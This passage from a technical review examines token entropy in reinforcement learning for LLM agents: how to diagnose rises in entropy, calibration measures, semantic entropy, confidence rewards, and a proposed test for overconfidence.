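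On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools, Qwen3-14B reached 36.9% with GRPO, 43.7% with ARPO and 47.6% with AEPO. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 32.0%, 38.8% and 45.6%. AEPO's gains can't be attributed to the branch penalty alone, because AEPO also keeps gradients that clipping would remove and gives larger advantages to uncertain tokens. Dong and colleagues observed that runs with high, stable entropy improved more reliably than runs with sharp swings. They compared different algorithms, so the stability may be a result of better training instead of its cause.

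Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, treat some of the uncertainty after tool calls as noise. They discard wrong trajectories in which every tool call failed, because the agent received no valid feedback to reason about. In the remaining trajectories, they enlarge the advantages of the most uncertain tokens after tool results. This is meant to encourage exploration, but in a wrong trajectory it enlarges negative advantages, which makes the alternatives the agent tried even less likely to be sampled again.

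Entropy after a tool result can't show whether branching there is worthwhile. An agent may be unsure whether to trust a page, or only unsure how to begin summarising it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by sampling several continuations and comparing their next commands and final rewards.

### Finding the cause of a rise

When entropy rises during training, the quickest check is to rerun a checkpoint saved before the rise, using the current tasks, tools and logging code. If its entropy is now higher than originally logged, something other than the policy has changed. Rerunning it with the original tasks and tools then shows whether the change was in the tasks or environment, or in sampling or logging.

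The task mix can change without anyone editing the dataset. Software that discards groups with equal rewards drops easy tasks once the agent always solves them, which can shift the mix towards harder tasks. If the harder tasks have higher entropy, the average rises. Logging entropy before the filter, or on a fixed set of held-out tasks, avoids this problem.

A rise in entropy needs a separate check when rollouts include text from another policy. *RAPO* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) inserts reasoning steps recorded from another agent into some of its rollouts. In these mixed rollouts, every step after the first has a 50% chance of being a recorded one. RAPO excludes the inserted tokens from the policy update, but they still affect the tokens the policy generates next. A rise in entropy may therefore reflect unfamiliar contexts instead of a more exploratory policy. RAPO also generates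 ordinary rollouts for each task, which are better for tracking entropy because they contain no inserted steps.

Zhang and colleagues also use entropy to judge whether an inserted step helped. The reward is larger when entropy was high before the insertion and fell after it. If entropy falls by half, from 0.8 to 0.4 nats, the reward is tanh(2 × 0.5) × 0.8, or 0.61. A misleading step that lowers entropy by steering the agent toward a wrong plan would also receive this reward, although the agent's total reward still depends on its final answer.

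Length needs checking even when the tasks are the same, because losing routine, low-entropy text can raise mean entropy on its own. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning became shorter in all eight environments they examined.

| Cause of the rise | What usually accompanies it | Check that separates it from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider search | New kinds of successful response | On fixed held-out tasks, pass@k rises and the additional successes use different methods |
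| Incoherent or overly random text | Falling accuracy, often with longer responses | Fresh samples contain more broken text or invalid commands, and pass@k falls |
| Shared templates | Fluent reasoning in the correct format | Retrieval accuracy falls towards chance on a fixed set of prompts |
| Stale or borrowed data | Mean surprisal and mean entropy disagree | The rise disappears on fresh rollouts written entirely by the current policy |
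| Changed task mix or environment | Different success rates by task type | The rise disappears when old and new checkpoints run the same tasks with the same tools |
| Changed length | More or fewer routine tokens, or more frequent tool calls | The mean changes, but entropy at matched decision points does not |
| Changed masking | A jump when the software or tool format changes | Old and new code give different entropies for the same saved trajectory |

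Several causes can occur together. An agent may find new solutions to some tasks while using templates for others, so pass@k and retrieval accuracy are more informative when calculated separately for each type of task. If pass@k rises only on the types where retrieval accuracy has not fallen, the average entropy curve combines useful exploration with template collapse.

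## Testing whether low entropy means overconfidence

Overconfidence means having more confidence than accuracy, so a test for it has to measure both. Suppose two agents have the same mean token entropy, 0.05 nats, and each gives its most common answer in 90% of samples. If that answer is right 90% of the time for the first agent and 60% of the time for the second, only the second is overconfident, and logging entropy alone would not reveal the difference.

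### Calibration error

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p turn out to be right. To check this, one sorts the predictions into bins and compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate. Here are 100 episodes from an imaginary agent:

| Confidence | Episodes | Average confidence | Success rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
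| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.70 | +0.24 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the episodes:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.17

ECE ignores the sign of the gaps, so an underconfident agent could have the same score. The signed average is a better measure of overconfidence. Here it is −0.02 + 0.03 + 0.12 = +0.13, which is the overall average confidence (0.76) minus the overall success rate (0.63).

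A confidence score can have a low ECE without helping anyone decide which episodes to check. For example, an agent that reported 0.63 for every episode would have an ECE of zero. AUROC measures how well the score separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent in the table has an AUROC of 0.59, assuming all episodes in a bin have the same confidence.

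The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects both properties, and lower scores are better. It is 0.261 for the table and 0.233 for the constant report of 0.63, so this agent's miscalibration raises the score by more than its weak ranking ability lowers it.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that ECE depends on the number and width of the bins, which can change which method ranks best. Bins with few episodes also produce gaps by chance. With 30 episodes and a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.7, the absolute gap would average about 0.07, so the +0.10 in the middle row could easily be noise.

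### Turning a trajectory into a confidence score

Entropy is measured in nats, so it must be converted to a number between 0 and 1 before it can go in such a table. One candidate is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000. Another candidate is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.99 at both lengths.

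If the agent succeeds 63% of the time at every trajectory length, the product of its token probabilities makes it look underconfident and their geometric mean makes it look overconfident. Neither number estimates the chance of success. The product is the probability of writing one exact text, and a correct solution may have a vast number of wordings.

A safer approach is to use one set of tasks to fit a curve that converts the score into a success rate, then test the curve on another set. A test of whether training made a policy overconfident should use a curve fitted to the old checkpoint. If the new checkpoint's scores rise but its success rate doesn't rise to match, the old curve will overestimate its success rate. Refitting the curve after training would hide the change.

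*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that a score correlated with trajectory length can seem to predict success merely because success is also correlated with length. It is therefore worth testing how well length alone predicts success.

Multiplying an agent's per-step confidences assumes that the steps are independent. It also treats one failed step as a failed episode, but an agent that retries a failed tool call can still complete the task. The paper instead estimates eventual success at several checkpoints along the trajectory and compares the estimates from each checkpoint separately with the final outcome.

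Pooling the checkpoints can hide calibration errors. Suppose an agent reports a confidence of 0.6 at turn 5 in 80 episodes, 65% of which succeed, and at turn 20 in 20 episodes, 40% of which succeed. The pooled success rate is 60%, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident by 20 percentage points at turn 20. In the paper's experiments, with four models and up to 50 steps, pooling hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

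### Does entropy collapse cause miscalibration?

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that calibration is worse when entropy collapses further. Its main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative coefficient rewards low entropy. It then compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses.

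As in the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct runs from the background section, GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was strongest with the coefficient of −0.001 and weakest with 0.002, which matches the order of the entropy collapse. The Llama runs follow a similar order:

| Tokens used in training | Final entropy (nats) | Gap between right and wrong responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero or negative advantage | 2.180 | Wider than under GRPO |
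| All (GRPO, four updates per batch) | 0.038 | Narrower than before training |
| Zero or positive advantage | 0.028 | Narrower than under GRPO |

The paper plots the log-probabilities but doesn't calculate a calibration error, and it calls the link only a potential correlation. The Qwen runs are stronger evidence than a plain correlation because the experiment deliberately varied the entropy coefficient. But for three reasons, I don't think they show that collapse causes overconfidence.

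Part of the result follows from the definitions. Average surprisal on fresh samples estimates entropy, so a policy with lower entropy generally gives its own responses higher probabilities. The rise in probability is therefore largely another measure of the entropy collapse.

The gap can also narrow without making the scores less informative. Suppose right responses average −0.20 nats per token and wrong ones −0.40, and training divides every log-probability by ten. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02 nats, but the responses stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Log-probabilities can't rise above zero, which makes some narrowing likely as entropy approaches zero.

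Ordinary GRPO more than doubled the Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics, so some of the additional confidence was justified. A causal test would measure the signed calibration gap in each of the four runs, with several random seeds per coefficient. Even then, the coefficient might affect calibration through accuracy or response length instead of entropy.

### Uncertainty over wording and over answers

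Token entropy treats two ways of writing the same answer as different outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France:

| Answer | Probability | Probability of the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.9, shared with "It's Paris" |
| "It's Paris" | 0.4 | 0.9, shared with "Paris" |
| "London" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The entropy over the three texts is 0.94 nats. The entropy over the two meanings, called the semantic entropy, is 0.33 nats. A smaller language model groups two sampled answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Its judgements agreed with human labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

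The estimator printed in the paper averages −ln p over the groups with equal weight, which would give 1.20 nats for the Paris example. Getting the correct value of 0.33 nats requires weighting each group by its probability.

Mathematics problems make grouping easier, because responses with the same final answer can count as equivalent. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* groups them this way, then weights each group by the summed probabilities of its responses. For long responses, I would instead weight each group by its number of responses. Under probability weighting, if two responses have total surprisals of 100 and 110 nats, the first gets 99.995% of the weight, although the sampler drew each once.

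Agents need a different grouping rule. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task. For example, clicking on a kettle in the search results may have the same effect as opening its page directly. Two nearly identical file paths, however, can lead to very different edits.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured both kinds of entropy on mathematics benchmarks. They sampled 32 responses per question from models before and after reinforcement learning. They computed answer entropy from the frequencies of the final answers, right or wrong, and counted all unfinished responses as the same answer.

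| Model | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL, 1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

Token entropy rose in both ProRL and DAPO-32B, but their answers became more consistent. The effective number of answers fell from 3.7 to 1.9 for ProRL and from 5.0 to 1.8 for DAPO-32B. In other models, including Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B, both token entropy and answer entropy fell. Those two started from the same model, but Skywork has lower token entropy (0.16 nats against 0.23) and higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

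Token entropy here is averaged over each trajectory, so changes in trajectory length or in the share of routine tokens may explain some of the rise. Even so, token entropy is clearly a poor guide to how settled the answers are.

Low answer entropy does not guarantee a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models before and after training. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty. On questions the base model almost never solved, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer.

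That pattern could come from overconfidence or from choosing questions by how often the model fails. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 20% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, and it would look badly overconfident if only those wrong answers were examined. The test has to group questions by the model's confidence and then count how many answers in each group are right.

### How well entropy predicts correctness

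Even if entropy isn't calibrated, it may still be useful for ranking responses. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this on partial solutions to 22 hard MATH-500 problems. They had Qwen3-1.7B write 32 solutions per problem and cut them off at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the reasoning steps. For each of 600 partial solutions, they sampled 16 continuations and used the share that reached the right answer as its value.

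Within problems, mean token entropy had an average rank correlation of −0.229 with this value (p = 0.002), so partial solutions with lower entropy tended to be better. The correlation was −0.141 when all the problems were pooled. The within-problem correlation is the relevant one for choosing between attempts at the same task, because differences in difficulty between problems can't affect it.

The correlation is weak and accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank. Mean entropy still did better than the other 20 measures tested, including several that used the correct answer. The p-value would be 0.042 after multiplying by 21 to allow for the number of measures. But this may be too low, because up to four partial solutions came from the same original solution.

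Hu and colleagues used this result in training. When every response to a problem failed, their method restarted from the partial solution whose entropy, averaged over similar ones, was lowest. On their own, these restarts raised average accuracy by 0.9 points compared with GRPO but lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points. Low entropy was useful for choosing where to restart, but using it also seems to have narrowed the search.

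*EDIS* uses the pattern of entropy over a response instead of its average, and summarises it in an instability score:

½ × (bursts + rebounds) × (1 + variance of token entropy)

A burst is a position where entropy is well above its value a fixed number of tokens earlier. A rebound is a position where entropy is well above its lowest value so far. The paper compared this score with mean entropy on 26,356 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

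| Measure | AUROC | Accuracy of the 10% of responses rated most certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean entropy | 0.673 | 61.0% |
| Instability score | 0.804 | 91.1% |

Some of this advantage could come from differences in difficulty between questions, but a second experiment controlled for this by choosing among 16 attempts at the same problem. Weighting votes by the instability score gave 60.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% when weighting by mean entropy and 46.2% for a simple majority vote. Mean entropy did better on one of the four benchmarks, AMC23 (60.8% to 55.8%).

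I doubt that the order of the entropies explains the whole gain. About half of all tokens have almost no entropy, so the lowest entropy so far soon falls close to zero, and after that every token above the threshold counts as a rebound. A burst needs only one high-entropy token at the right distance after a low-entropy one. The score therefore largely counts high-entropy tokens, and the count tends to grow with length.

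Shuffling the token entropies within each response and recomputing the score would show how much their order contributes. So would comparing the score with length alone, which the paper's main comparison leaves out, and with summed entropy. The paper's stated limitations are that the thresholds need tuning for each model and that the tests covered only mathematics.

Entropy on the prompt is less useful for predicting accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy* found that the average rank correlation between a model's entropy on a problem's tokens and its accuracy on that problem was only 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.21 for Llama.

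### Calibration in agents

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident, and attributed this to noise in the retrieved information. A search result may make the next tokens easy to predict even if it is wrong, so a wrong result could lower both entropy and accuracy.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses features of the whole trajectory, such as the entropy of early steps and how stable confidence is within and between steps, to predict whether the trajectory will succeed. Entropy is one input, and the predictor learns from outcomes how it relates to success. This is more defensible than treating low entropy as confidence.

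Another approach is to have the agent state its confidence and to reward it for being accurate. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method from Damani and colleagues, the model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reward as

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward works out as

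p² − (c − p)²

The best confidence to state is therefore p. If p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6 and 0.20 for stating 1. The expected reward for an honest report is p², so the model still gains from giving better answers. Under an ordinary correctness reward, the expected reward is 0.6 whatever confidence the model states, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such a reward encourages guessing when the model is unsure.

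*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty needs a limit. A logarithmic penalty would also favour honest reports, but a model with p = 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, less than the 0 it would earn by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With the squared penalty, an honest attempt earns at least as much on average as a deliberate wrong answer.

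Low entropy can interfere with this training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* points out that GRPO learns only from the confidence values that the model samples. If every response states 0.95, right answers earn 0.9975 and wrong ones −0.9025, but the group has no sample to show that 0.6 would have been a better report. Entropy at the confidence tokens can therefore be low long before the stated confidence is accurate. After successful training, low entropy at those tokens is harmless, since a model that reliably writes "0.6" on questions it gets right 60% of the time is well calibrated.

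*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses a squared penalty, and asks the model for its confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewards an agent when the confidence it states at each step matches the outcome of the whole episode. The outcomes come from the rollouts that GRPO already samples for each task. Training with recorded trajectories from a Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The success rate among the 10% of steps with the highest confidence was about 4.3 times the average.

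In live training on ALFWorld, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. AUROC for early steps also improved, which matters because an agent could lower its ECE just by stating the average success rate every time. Rewarding calibration directly can therefore improve it without a target for entropy.

### A test for overconfidence

The following test compares a checkpoint from before entropy fell with one from after. Both run on the same held-out tasks, with the same tools, sampling settings and length limits. The test needs an environment that can return to a saved state. Both checkpoints should also be tested from the same saved states, so that differences in which situations they reach don't affect the comparison.

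```
for each held-out task, and each saved state in it:
    sample 16 complete turns and group them by command
    favourite = most common command in the first 8 turns
    agreement = share of the last 8 turns that chose favourite

    continue every turn that chose favourite to the end of its episode
    success = share of those episodes that succeeded

    save agreement, success, token count, turn number and entropy
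```

Using separate samples to choose the favourite command and to measure agreement avoids overstating how consistently the agent chooses it. If an agent picks evenly between two commands, the more common one will make up 64% of eight samples on average, rather than 50%. Commands with the same effect should be grouped together. For a task that ends in a single answer, samples can be grouped by that answer.

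The results go into a table of success by level of agreement. These figures are invented:

| Agreement | States before | Success before | States after | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.6 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 30% | 55% | 20% | 50% |
| Above 0.9 | 20% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 52.5% | 100% | 56% |

The agent has become much more consistent and slightly more successful. If each level of agreement still corresponded to the same success rate as before training, overall success would be 71%. It is 56%, so the agent's consistency now overstates its chance of success by 15 points. This comparison doesn't assume that 90% agreement should mean 90% success, which would be unreasonable for an action in the middle of a long task. Resampling whole tasks with the bootstrap described earlier can give a confidence interval for the 15-point gap.

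The agent's most frequent command may have a low success rate because the task is nearly impossible from that state. To check whether the command was a mistake, one can force the agent to take another plausible command from the same state and run those episodes to the end as well. If the alternative succeeds more often, the agent was confidently choosing a worse action. If no alternative does better, the agent's consistent choice was justified even though it usually fails. The alternatives should include commands the agent rarely chooses, since a collapsed policy may never sample the better one.

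One should then make the same table for separate bands of length and for early and late turns, counting episodes that hit the length limit as failures. Otherwise, good results on short episodes could hide a pattern like the long, low-entropy failures that Zhou and colleagues found in some agent set-ups. Within each band, one can sort the states by token entropy and compare the shortfall in the lowest fifth with the shortfall in the rest. If it is no larger in the lowest fifth, low token entropy isn't a useful warning of overconfidence for that agent.
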